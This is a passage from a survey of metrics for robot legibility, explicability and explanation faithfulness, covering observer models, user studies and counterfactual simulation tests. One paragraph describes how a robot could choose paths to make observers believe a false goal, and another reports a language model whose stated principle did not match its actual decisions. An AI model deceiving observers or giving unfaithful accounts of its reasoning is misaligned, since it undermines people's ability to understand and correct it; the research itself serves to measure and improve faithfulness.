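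The questionnaires gave a misleading picture of predictability. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some wrongly remembered the direct motion as having started towards the wrong cup. The researchers concluded that people had rationalised whichever motion was easier to work with as the one they would have expected. In an online follow-up, 16 people thought about the movement they expected, then watched videos of both motions without doing the task. They picked the direct motion as the one they expected about 70% of the time. A study of predictability should therefore record people's expectations before they see the robot move.

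### One observer for all three measures

The definitions so far assume different observers. For legibility, the observer is unsure of the goal but certain that it is on the list of possible goals. For explicability, the observer has one model of the agent, which may be wrong. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives all three measures from a single observer who considers several models of the agent and updates the probability of each one as the agent acts.

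One of these models, M₀, stands for anything the observer hasn't thought of, including a malfunction. It gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random, and the observer initially considers it less likely than the other models. The measures are then:

Explicability = Σ P(M | behaviour so far), summed over every model except M₀

Legibility = Σ P(M | behaviour so far), summed over the models other than M₀ that contain the true goal

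Predictability = Σ P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far, M) × P(M | behaviour so far), summed over every model

(The paper's last formula has P(M), the belief before the agent did anything, where it needs the updated belief.)

The older definitions are special cases. If M₀ has probability zero and the models differ only in their goals, legibility is again the observer's belief in the true goal. If there is only one model besides M₀, and the observer assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, explicability falls as the plan's extra cost rises, as in the distance formula. If that one model is also correct and M₀ has probability zero, the third formula reduces to ordinary predictability.

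The unknown model, M₀, makes a big difference when behaviour is strange. Suppose the vacuum could also do a lap of the dining room before taking the side door, which adds six steps whatever its goal. The owner initially assigns a probability of 49.5% to each goal and 1% to M₀. With either goal, the vacuum takes each of the three routes with a probability proportional to e^(−extra steps), while under M₀ all three are equally likely.

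| Route | Extra steps to charger | Extra steps to kitchen | Legibility without M₀ | Legibility with M₀ | Explicability with M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main door | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Side door | 2 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lap, then side door | 8 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The lap is equally wasteful for both goals, so without M₀ it has no effect on legibility. With M₀, the owner concludes that the robot is broken or doing something else. Legibility can never be higher than explicability because it adds up only some of the same probabilities, so an inexplicable plan is also illegible. An explicable plan can be illegible too, as in the main door example. Predictability, however, can be higher than explicability. If the robot wanders into a corridor with only one way out, the owner can predict its next move without knowing why it is there.

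*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan et al., 2020) had already tested an earlier version of the theory. Participants saw part of a robot's path through an office and were asked what its goal was. The instructions mentioned coffee and mail but said that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture also included a plant and a bin. One path made a long detour that ruled out the mail, because the robot could not turn back. By the older definition this was strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people named neither coffee nor mail. On a more direct path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. This is good evidence that people consider goals beyond those listed when behaviour is odd. However, the instructions and the extra objects encouraged them to do this, and the effect might be weaker without those hints.

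The other two tests were less decisive. People found a path slightly more surprising when the map offered more routes close to the one they expected (8.2 against 7.6 on a ten-point scale), as the theory predicts, but only 22 responses were included. The theory also predicts that a path is equally explicable whether it fits one goal or two. Two groups of about 30 people gave average surprise ratings of 1.9 and 2.2 out of 7. The difference was not significant, but a test with groups of that size could easily miss a small effect.

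A robot can use the same mathematics to deceive, by choosing a path that maximises the observer's belief in a false goal. The observer will feel just as confident as with a legible path, so confidence alone is a poor measure of legibility. Explicable behaviour can also mislead. If the observer misunderstands how the robot works, a robot that always does what the observer expects will reinforce that misunderstanding. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie.

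### Scores that depend on a guess about the observer

The main weakness of these measures is that designers have to guess what the observer believes, and a different guess can give a very different score. The observer of Persiani and Hellström, for example, compares costs by dividing them:

R(G) = cost of the cheapest plan for G / cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions

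The belief in G is proportional to e^(R(G)/τ), where a larger τ means that the observer draws weaker conclusions. When the vacuum takes the side door, R is 6/8 = 0.75 for the charger and 6/12 = 0.5 for the kitchen. The belief in the charger is then 92% with τ = 0.1 and 62% with τ = 0.5. With the observer model of Dragan and colleagues, it is 98%. Legibility scores are therefore comparable only if researchers calculated them with the same observer model. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to adjust how legible a robot's movements are. It uses a calculated substitute for people's real beliefs, which it describes as impractical to obtain directly.

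Persiani and Hellström add that the relevant model is the observer's model of what the *robot* knows and can do. An owner may know about the side door but believe that the vacuum can't get over its threshold, so the supposedly legible route would make no sense to them. To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what the observer thinks about the robot, which psychologists call a second-order theory of mind.

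One approach is to learn the observer's model from data. Chakraborti and colleagues describe work in which people labelled the actions in a robot's plans with the tasks they seemed to belong to, and an algorithm learned which plans people could make sense of. They point out that a person may be able to label an action without having expected it. They also doubt that a model learned from a crowd will suit an individual, and the five different ideas about HERB's reach support this doubt.

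Another approach needs fewer exact probabilities. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes plans that leave the observer with at most j possible goals, or with possible plans that differ by at most d. The observer may perceive only part of what happens. An owner listening from the next room, for instance, might know that the vacuum is moving but not which way. The designer must still know what the observer can perceive and which plans the observer considers possible.

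Designers can also choose the wrong thing to communicate. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, argue that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, not its destination, which is obviously the far end. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side, particularly if it updated its choice as they moved, than when it signalled its destination. They also rated the robot as more competent and the encounter as less demanding. Motion could therefore score highly on a destination-based metric without helping the pedestrian much.

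Their observer model also allows for distraction, with a parameter λ that divides every cost. With λ = 4 instead of 1, the belief that the side-door vacuum is going to its charger falls from 98% to 73%, and it approaches 50% as λ increases further. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently show a benefit. The researchers also measured how early each person committed to a passing side, which tests legibility more directly than the formula because it doesn't require guessing what people believe.

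### Language models as observers

A language model could replace the human observer, which would be much cheaper than a user study. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models infer goals. Each model was given a description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, and had to pick the most likely goal or goals. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that uses *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already performed.

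These are the percentages of problems in which the answer included the true goal:

| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 69 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 77 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 45 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 25 |

GPT-OSS seems to beat the landmark program when there is little evidence, but with 10% of the actions it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the program. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. An observer like that would be useless for measuring legibility, because its answers barely depend on what the agent does. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model when the researchers ran the tests, improved with more evidence, and newer models may do better still. However, the test doesn't quite measure legibility, which depends on the first few actions, because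 it used actions from random points in the plan.

A model that is better than people at inferring goals would also be a poor substitute for them, since it would call a path legible when most people found it confusing. A substitute has to share people's mistakes and blind spots. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) devised checks for whether a language model accounts for what a human observer can't see. In one scene, a robot steps legibly towards its goal but has a label on its head that reads "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. In another, the observer's view is too blurred to judge the robot's movement. The language model has to predict what the human would think, so it should ignore the label in the first scene and say that the human can't tell in the second.

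## Measuring whether people understand the explanation

After a robot announces its goal, such as "I am going to recharge", researchers can measure how the announcement affects the listener. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out a scheme for this in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, and several later studies of goal explanations use their questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues assume that a good explanation satisfies users and gives them an accurate mental model of the system. That mental model should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Any of these steps can fail, so they recommend measuring each one separately.

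### Satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the *goodness* of an explanation from users' *satisfaction* with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. People who have used the system report their satisfaction by rating eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover whether they understand how the system works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, and whether it helps them use the system, helps them reach their goals, and shows them how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

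The researchers started with nine statements and had 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI judge how essential each one was. They dropped one about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance in such a small group. (Eight statements can earn at most 40 points, so the volunteers probably used the nine-statement version.)

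The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. The test therefore shows that the scale can distinguish careful explanations from careless ones, but not that people would give low ratings to a well-written but false explanation.

### Mental models and predictions

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so having them demonstrate their understanding is a better test. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen ways to do this. Participants can think aloud while they use the system, draw a diagram of how it works or look for mistakes researchers planted in an explanation. In a quicker task, called ShadowBox Lite, they list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and compare their list with an expert's.

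Researchers can score the answers by splitting them into single statements and calculating what percentage of an expert's statements each participant gave. Suppose an expert's account of the vacuum contains six statements, including "It goes home when the bin is full". An owner who gives three of them, plus a false one, scores 50% for completeness. Researchers should also count the false statement, because otherwise an owner could score high by guessing a lot.

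Researchers can also ask participants to predict what the system will do. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, describes both this forward test and a counterfactual one, in which participants see the situation, the system's decision and the explanation, then say what would have to change for the system to decide differently. For example, researchers might ask the owner of a robot vacuum that has just stopped cleaning what would have kept it going. If it stopped because of its dust bin, "a fuller battery" would be the wrong answer.

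Hoffman and colleagues advise collecting a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and including unusual cases in the test. The reasons matter because people can be right by accident. An owner who thinks the infrared robot has a map will predict its route correctly until somebody plugs in a heater. Prediction scores also depend on the agent. If it picks at random from three equally good actions, as the agent at the red light does, nobody can predict its choice more than a third of the time in the long run, however good the explanation is.

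Tests of understanding can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They suggest giving 10 to 12 participants a full mental-model test and checking whether their scores match their performance. If the two match, later studies could measure performance alone.

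### Trust and joint performance

Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale also has eight statements, adapted from older questionnaires. One is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who understands an imperfect system should disagree with that, so a higher score is not always better. The important question is whether people trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

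Suppose a robot vacuum announces 100 times that it is going to recharge, and does so 72 times. One owner believes every announcement and is right 72 times. Another has noticed that the robot gets stuck when there are toys near the sofa. She believes 75 of the announcements, of which 70 come true, and doubts the other 25, of which 23 prove false, so she is right 93 times. She would probably give the robot a lower trust rating than the first owner would, although she is better at judging when to rely on it.

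Researchers can measure this kind of trust by recording when people follow the system's advice. They should measure it more than once, because trust changes with experience. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a review which found that people often start with low trust in robots and gain trust over time, while trust in AI without a body often starts high and falls. An explanation might therefore seem to raise or lower trust just because of when researchers measured it.

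Finally, researchers can measure how well the person and the system work together by counting completed tasks, errors, or the practice trials people need to reach a set standard. These measures can conflict, because a person who reads an explanation before approving each action will work more slowly but may prevent more accidents. The best comparison group uses the same system with its explanations switched off, since comparing against people who have no system would measure the combined benefit of the system and its explanations.

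### Measures that need no participants

User studies are slow and expensive, and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they can also mislead. Researchers may design a study that favours their own explanations. Participants may also be satisfied with an explanation whose logic differs from the agent's, in which case it is unclear what the study has evaluated. He proposes four measures that researchers can calculate without participants. D is a difference in performance, while R, F and S are penalties that they subtract from the agent's performance:

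| Measure | Calculation | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, performance difference | Performance of the opaque model − performance of the best transparent model | 99.5% − 95.5% = 4 points | Whether the two models make the same decisions |
| R, rules | λ × (rules in the explanation − c) | 0.005 × (5 − 1) = 2 points | Whether each rule is easy to understand |
| F, features | λ × (inputs used − c) | 0.005 × (10 − 7) = 1.5 points | Whether the user knows what the inputs mean |
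| S, stability | λ × (1 − similarity) | 0.03 × (1 − 1/3) = 2 points | Whether the explanation is true |

The designer chooses λ, the size of the penalty, and c, the number of rules or features an explanation can have before the penalty applies. To calculate S, the designer changes the data slightly, generates the explanation again and compares the two versions. If the first version cites the battery and the dust bin, and the second cites the battery and the room, they share one of the three features cited, so their similarity is 1/3.

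D measures how much performance a company would lose by using a model that people can read. Rosenfeld writes that if D is zero, the two models are equivalent and the company should use the transparent one. The recommendation is sensible, but models that perform equally well may not be equivalent. Two models that are each right 95% of the time could disagree in up to 10% of cases, so the transparent one would not necessarily explain the other's decisions. Rosenfeld also describes D as the gap between the agent and the logic of its explanation. Defined that way, D has the same weakness as the reward gap for policy graphs.

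R and F are based on the assumption that simpler explanations are better. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred complex explanations that gave several causes, and conclude that the best level of complexity depends on the setting. A metric that counts rules can also give a useless explanation a good score. For example, "It intends to drive forward" is a single rule with no penalty, and it would be perfectly stable if the robot gave it every time.

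Rosenfeld says that the measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias, but a designer can still choose settings that favour a particular explanation. For example, raising c from 1 to 5 would remove the penalty for the five rules in the table. He suggests using theory or user studies to set these values, so the measures may still depend on participants. His evidence against user studies includes one with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform worse. This result is a good reason to doubt that explanations always help, but researchers needed a user study to discover it.

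Like the interpretability score for policy graphs, Rosenfeld's measures are useful for comparing many designs cheaply before testing a few of them on people.

### Explaining self-driving cars

*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* tested which kinds of explanation people like. First, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animated traffic videos and wrote explanations of what one car did. They answered separate prompts about why the car chose its actions to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Then 382 other people each rated 13 of these explanations on how detailed, satisfying and complete they were, and on whether they helped the reader judge when to trust the car.

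People rated the answers about purpose significantly higher than the answers about changes to the scene. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals or intentions, the better they rated it, and this predicted quality better than anything else the researchers measured. Writers were just as likely to mention a car's mental states when the researchers called it self-driving. This supports the use of goals in explanations of machines, but there are some reasons for caution:

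- The prompt about changes did not ask why the car acted as it did, but the raters judged every answer as an explanation of exactly that.
- Ratings varied greatly within each kind. In one scene, an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. Both were answers to the prompt about purpose. An answer about how the pedestrians influenced the car averaged 4.78.
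- The raters did not predict what the car would do next, so the study shows which explanations people like and not which ones help them.

The preference may also depend on the system. The researchers cite an earlier study of a simple program that decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants in that study were more satisfied with explanations of what would have changed the decision, such as having had fewer drinks, than with explanations of what caused it. The researchers suggest that people treat a self-driving car as an agent with goals and a simple calculator as a mechanism.

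*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) studied whether explanations can correct a mistaken belief. The researchers modified the neural network that plans a real car's path so that it chose paths using labelled concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and displayed each concept's probability on a screen. On a private test site, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the cause, but the screen suggested that the car was detecting a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place.

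In a follow-up study, 120 people watched videos of this and two similar incidents online. Half of them saw the car's explanation, and the others read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone then rated their agreement with the safety driver's original, mistaken theory. Those who saw the explanation averaged 3.37 out of 7, against 5.46 for the others. This is a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). For the individual incidents, the difference ranged from 0.83 to 1.39.

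However, people could reject the driver's theory simply by believing the screen. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth incident because they later discovered that the braking was caused by a fault in another part of the planner, not by the concept on the screen. The explanation had still shifted people's opinions significantly in that incident, as in the other three. The test therefore measures how persuasive an explanation is, and researchers have to check separately whether it is true.

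The safety driver's behavior is better evidence of appropriate trust, although it comes from a single driver. In tests with a cyclist, the car always stopped safely, but the screen showed a probability below 1% for the concept "close to cyclist". The driver became more careful and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and only a separate safety system had stopped the car.

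### Explaining inferred goals

*Goal recognisers* are programs that watch an agent and infer its goal. Their users may want to know why they inferred that goal and not another. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) explain the inference by picking out the action that best supports the inferred goal. They measure support by *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times more likely an action is under one goal than under another. To explain why the program rejected a goal, they give the action that counts most strongly against it and an action that would have supported it.

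The researchers first compared the program's choices with people's. Three students watched 15 scenes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage places, and marked the most important actions. The program's choices fully matched theirs in 11 scenes for "why" questions and 14 for "why not" questions. In some of the scenes where the choices differed, the students had given the same action as the answer to both questions. When the researchers later showed them both versions, all three preferred the program's. This suggests that people's own explanations are an imperfect standard, but three people who had already taken part are too few to be sure.

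In a second study, 65 people watched six Sokoban scenes, saw the program's output and predicted the player's goal. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The 32 people who also saw explanations scored significantly higher than the 33 who did not (p = 0.03). In groups of this size, that p-value corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation.

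The evidence on trust is weaker. The group with explanations rated the program significantly more reliable (p = 0.03) and safer (p = 0.02), but the differences in confidence (p = 0.10) and predictability (p = 0.18) were not significant. None of the four would pass a standard correction for four tests, which requires p below 0.0125. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that better understanding fosters trust, but the explanations could have affected trust directly, for example by making the program look more sophisticated. Satisfaction was high, at 86 to 89 out of 100, but only the group with explanations rated it, so there was no comparison.

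Their third study, on detecting illegal fishing, had four groups. One had no goal recogniser, one had the recogniser alone, and two had the recogniser with different kinds of explanation. This design separates the benefit of the explanations from that of the recogniser. The researchers report that their explanations led to better decisions than the conditions without them.

### When people like an explanation that doesn't help

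da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, deliberately included cases in which the recogniser was wrong. Their participants saw what a team of planetary rovers had done so far and rated how likely each of six missions was, from 1 to 7. Two of the six were correct. The participants then saw the recogniser's prediction and rated the missions again, and did so once more after an explanation.

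An *impact explanation* named the most likely missions and the actions that had raised their probabilities the most. A *critique explanation* added evidence for or against the prediction, for example that one rover had driven towards a place the predicted missions didn't require and that all the actions so far fitted two other missions. Of the 141 people whose answers the researchers kept, about a third saw only impact explanations, a third only critiques, and a third both.

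These are the average ratings that people gave to the two correct missions:

| Recogniser's prediction | Critique-only group: before | After critique | Group that saw both: before | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both missions right | 5.09 | 5.56 | 5.43 | 5.80 |
| One right, one wrong | 4.60 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 5.26 |
| Both wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 4.79 |

"Before" means after people saw the prediction but before they saw any explanation. When the recogniser was at least partly right, critiques raised the ratings of correct missions by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and these increases were statistically significant. Critiques had no significant effect when the recogniser was completely wrong, which was when people most needed them. Impact explanations had no significant effect in any condition.

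People who saw both kinds of explanation still rated critiques higher on five of six qualities, including how well they helped in judging the missions and deciding when to trust the recogniser. The two kinds tied on the sixth, whether they contained misleading or irrelevant information. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate explanations by such ratings alone. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, which similarly found that the explanations users considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped.

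One possible reason is that people judge an explanation by how thorough it looks. Critiques of wrong predictions were much longer than impact explanations, and da Silva Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that people generally prefer longer explanations. But when the recogniser was right, the critique added only one sentence, which said that all the actions fitted the predicted missions. That sentence was apparently enough to raise people's ratings, while detailed objections to a wrong prediction had little effect.

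The study doesn't prove that people ignore criticism. The researchers suggest that their critiques may have been too mild or their paid online participants not engaged enough. Participants had already rated the missions twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. One measure was also not very sensitive because it averaged the ratings of all four incorrect missions. If people had lowered their ratings of the two wrongly predicted missions by half a point, the average would have fallen by only a quarter of a point.

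Even so, a study that included only correct predictions would have missed the problem and found that critiques were popular and helpful. Researchers should therefore also test explanations on cases where the agent fails or the explanation is wrong, and report those results separately.

### A user study for policy graphs

The user study that Montese and colleagues left for future work could show participants short clips of the cooks in Overcooked and ask them to predict what a cook will do next and say how sure they are. One group would see no explanation, a second would see the intention that the graph attributes to the cook, and a third would see an intention taken from a different moment in the game. The second and third groups would also rate how satisfied they were with the explanation. If the third group was as satisfied as the second but predicted worse, satisfaction would be a poor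 measure of understanding. If the third group predicted as well as the second, the attributed intentions would not be helping people predict what the cook does.

The clips should include failures, such as the cook that carries soup to the service tile but never delivers it. The participants should not be the people who wrote the list of desires, since a customer may not know the difference between "start cooking" and "cook".

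A user study could also help choose the commitment threshold. The graph shows how many explanations will be wrong at each threshold, but only an experiment can show how many wrong ones people will tolerate before they stop paying attention.

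## Testing an explanation's claims by running the agent

Participants in a user study may believe a false explanation, so checking whether it is true requires running the agent. Most explanations imply how the agent would act in other situations. If a robot vacuum stopped cleaning because its battery was low, it should carry on when the battery is full and nothing else has changed. In a *simulation test*, researchers use the explanation to predict what the agent will do in an altered situation, run the agent there, and count how often the predictions are correct.

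Running the agent in chosen situations can reveal errors that a log of ordinary behaviour would not. For example, a single run with a heater in the kitchen could show that the infrared robot is not following a map. But this method requires control over the agent's situation, which an auditor with only a log doesn't have.

### Precision and generality

*Counterfactual simulatability*, which means judging an explanation by its predictions for altered inputs, goes back at least to 2017. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) first applied it to explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a language model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Its explanation implies that it would also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, that answer is correct, but the explanation misrepresented how the model decides.

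They proposed two measures:

Precision = correct predictions / altered situations for which the explanation implies a prediction

Generality = 1 − average similarity between two of those situations

"It recharges when the battery is below 15%" applies in every room and at every time of day. "It recharges when the battery is at 12% and it is in the hall" may be just as precise, but its generality is low because it covers only nearly identical situations. Precision resembles the reliability score for policy graphs, and generality resembles the interpretability score. However, generality depends on how varied the situations are, whereas the interpretability score depends on how often the agent meets them. An explanation that covers varied but rare situations, such as power cuts and Christmas trees, could be very general but rarely useful.

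In the experiment, language models wrote ten altered questions for each explanation. People decided which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers discarded questions for which it implied none. What an explanation implies often depends on what the reader knows. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, but only to someone who knows pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues told people to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and fill any gaps with common sense.

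On yes-or-no questions requiring several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, where guessing would score about 50%. To check that the measure worked, the researchers also made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). Disagreement between raters can't explain this, because their plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39 with each other. Precision was also unrelated to generality, so researchers need to measure both.

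Predictions are harder to score when many outputs are acceptable, as with a summary of a document. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the observer predict a set of possible outputs, as long as it is much smaller than the set of everything the model could write. A prediction is correct if the actual output is in the set. The same approach would suit plans. A cook that intends to serve soup could take any of several routes to the service tile, and an observer who expects one of the short routes should be scored as correct if the cook takes any of them.

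### What the explanation adds

High precision may owe little to the explanation if the observer could have made the same predictions without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have observers predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, then:

Normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

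Suppose an owner's neighbours correctly predict what the vacuum will do in 90 of 100 situations, and in 92 after they hear the explanation. They improved by two out of a possible ten, so the explanation's score is 0.2. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct after the explanation, and a negative score means the predictions got worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models read a model's explanation of its decision for one patient, then predicted its decision for another patient who differed in at most two facts. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger.

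However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. The average gain can be positive even when some explanations mislead, so researchers should report how often explanations mislead as well as how often they help.

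Developers can also use the test to train a model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for written reasoning that let an observer model predict its answers to altered questions. This raised the observer's score by 35 points when the alteration was a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points on more varied questions.

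### Three agents in Crafter

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, applied the simulation test to agents that act over time. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, sleeps and deals with monsters. They trained three agents by reinforcement learning with different rewards:

- *Diamond Seeker* earned extra reward for achievements related to diamonds.
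- *Item Hoarder* earned extra reward for carrying more items.
- *Pacifist* lost reward for attacking monsters.

All three may take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain them.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a game state and a user's question. In ten scenarios, the user asks why the agent did something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. In eleven, the user asks what the agent would do if something were different. In another ten, the user asks when it would do something, such as sleep, and in the last ten, the user asks about its immediate or future plan.

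After a method has answered the question, a language model writes five tests based on the answer. Each test consists of a claim from the answer, a change to the game state and a prediction of the action the agent will then take. A program makes the change, runs the agent and compares its action with the prediction. *Faithfulness* is the share of correct predictions. Three runs of each scenario gave 615 tests per method.

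Kim and colleagues compared several ways of producing the explanations:

| Method | Fluency | Faithfulness, all questions | Faithfulness, plan questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Language model that uses the tools freely | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Language model that uses the tools in a fixed sequence | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
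| The same, then general self-reflection | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| The same, then a check of each claim | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The language model alone wrote almost perfect prose, but its explanations led to correct predictions only one time in seven. Giving it tools hardly helped. Two of the tools estimate which facts or moments mattered most, and the model stated these estimates confidently even though they can be wrong.

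Asking the model to reflect on its draft did no better than leaving the draft unrevised either, so the improvement from claim checking did not come from giving the model a second chance to write. The researchers scored self-reflection in a separate run, in which claim checking got 0.40. Within that run, the difference between the two was 0.22, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.28 in the table. Claim checking did better in 34 of the run's 41 scenarios. However, claim checking used about 2.6 times as much text per question as the fixed sequence without it.

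### One claim from draft to verdict

One of the researchers' examples is the draft claim "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron." The language model checks it in four steps:

1. It separates the claim from the rest of the draft so that it can test it alone.
2. It looks for the claim's source. If this is one of the unreliable tools, or the model's general knowledge of the game, the claim needs a test.
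3. It plans a change that could contradict the claim. Here, it can remove everything related to iron from the game state.
4. It runs the agent in the changed state. If the agent no longer makes the pickaxe, the model marks the claim as corroborated and can keep it. If the agent makes the pickaxe anyway, the model marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the result is unclear, it leaves the claim out or expresses doubt.

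The model can use up to three tool calls per claim. It can edit the state directly or use a program that searches for a small change that would alter the agent's action.

If the agent still makes a stone pickaxe after the iron is removed, that would not conclusively refute the claim that it is trying to get iron. A player in Crafter needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so an agent trying to get iron might make one before it has found any. Removing the iron tests whether the agent is reacting to iron, but not whether iron is its goal. A better test of the goal would be to let the agent keep playing with its new pickaxe and see whether it heads for iron when some comes into view.

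An action can also have two sufficient causes. Suppose the vacuum's battery is low and its dust bin is full, and either would send it home. If the owner only charges the battery or only empties the bin, the vacuum still goes home because of the other problem. Testing one cause at a time would therefore refute both explanations, even though either cause would have been enough. To detect this, the model would have to change both facts together.

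### Why 0.46 is not the share of true statements

A faithfulness score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements in the explanations were true. A true statement such as "The agent avoids zombies" can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, the evaluator might put a zombie to the agent's right and predict that the agent will move left, but the agent moves up instead. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck, though this is less likely with Crafter's 17 possible actions than with a yes-or-no answer. All five tests could also come from the same sentence.

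The tests also differ between explanations. An explanation that describes a few simple reactions will probably get easier tests than one that describes a long-term strategy. Kim and colleagues say the score is suitable for comparing methods with the same evaluator, but not as an absolute measure. When they replaced the evaluator with a smaller model, claim checking scored 0.28 and every other method in that comparison scored 0.17 or less.

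Some of the advantage may come from the checks resembling the final tests. A claim-checked explanation can include the result of an edit the model made to the state, and the evaluator can then propose the same edit. Kim and colleagues gave such copied tests less weight in a later experiment with tabular data, but they describe no similar correction for Crafter. They also did not test a method that makes as many extra queries to the agent without aiming them at particular claims.

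An answer to "What is the model's future plan?" may list several steps, but each test checks only one action in an edited state. The score of 0.48 for plans is good evidence that claim checking improves these answers, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would carry out the whole plan. To measure that, the researchers would have to let the agent continue and compare its next 20 or 50 actions with the steps in the explanation.

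### Knowing the task or knowing the model

The later experiment used three well-known datasets on diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending. The evaluator predicted whether a change to someone's record would raise or lower a classifier's estimate, such as the probability that the person has diabetes. Guessing would score about 0.5. Claim checking scored 0.70, and the language model alone scored 0.74, even though it couldn't query the classifiers.

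The language model could do this because the classifiers' behavior matched general knowledge. High blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, and any good diabetes classifier will have learned that. An explanation that describes the disease will therefore predict the classifier's outputs fairly well.

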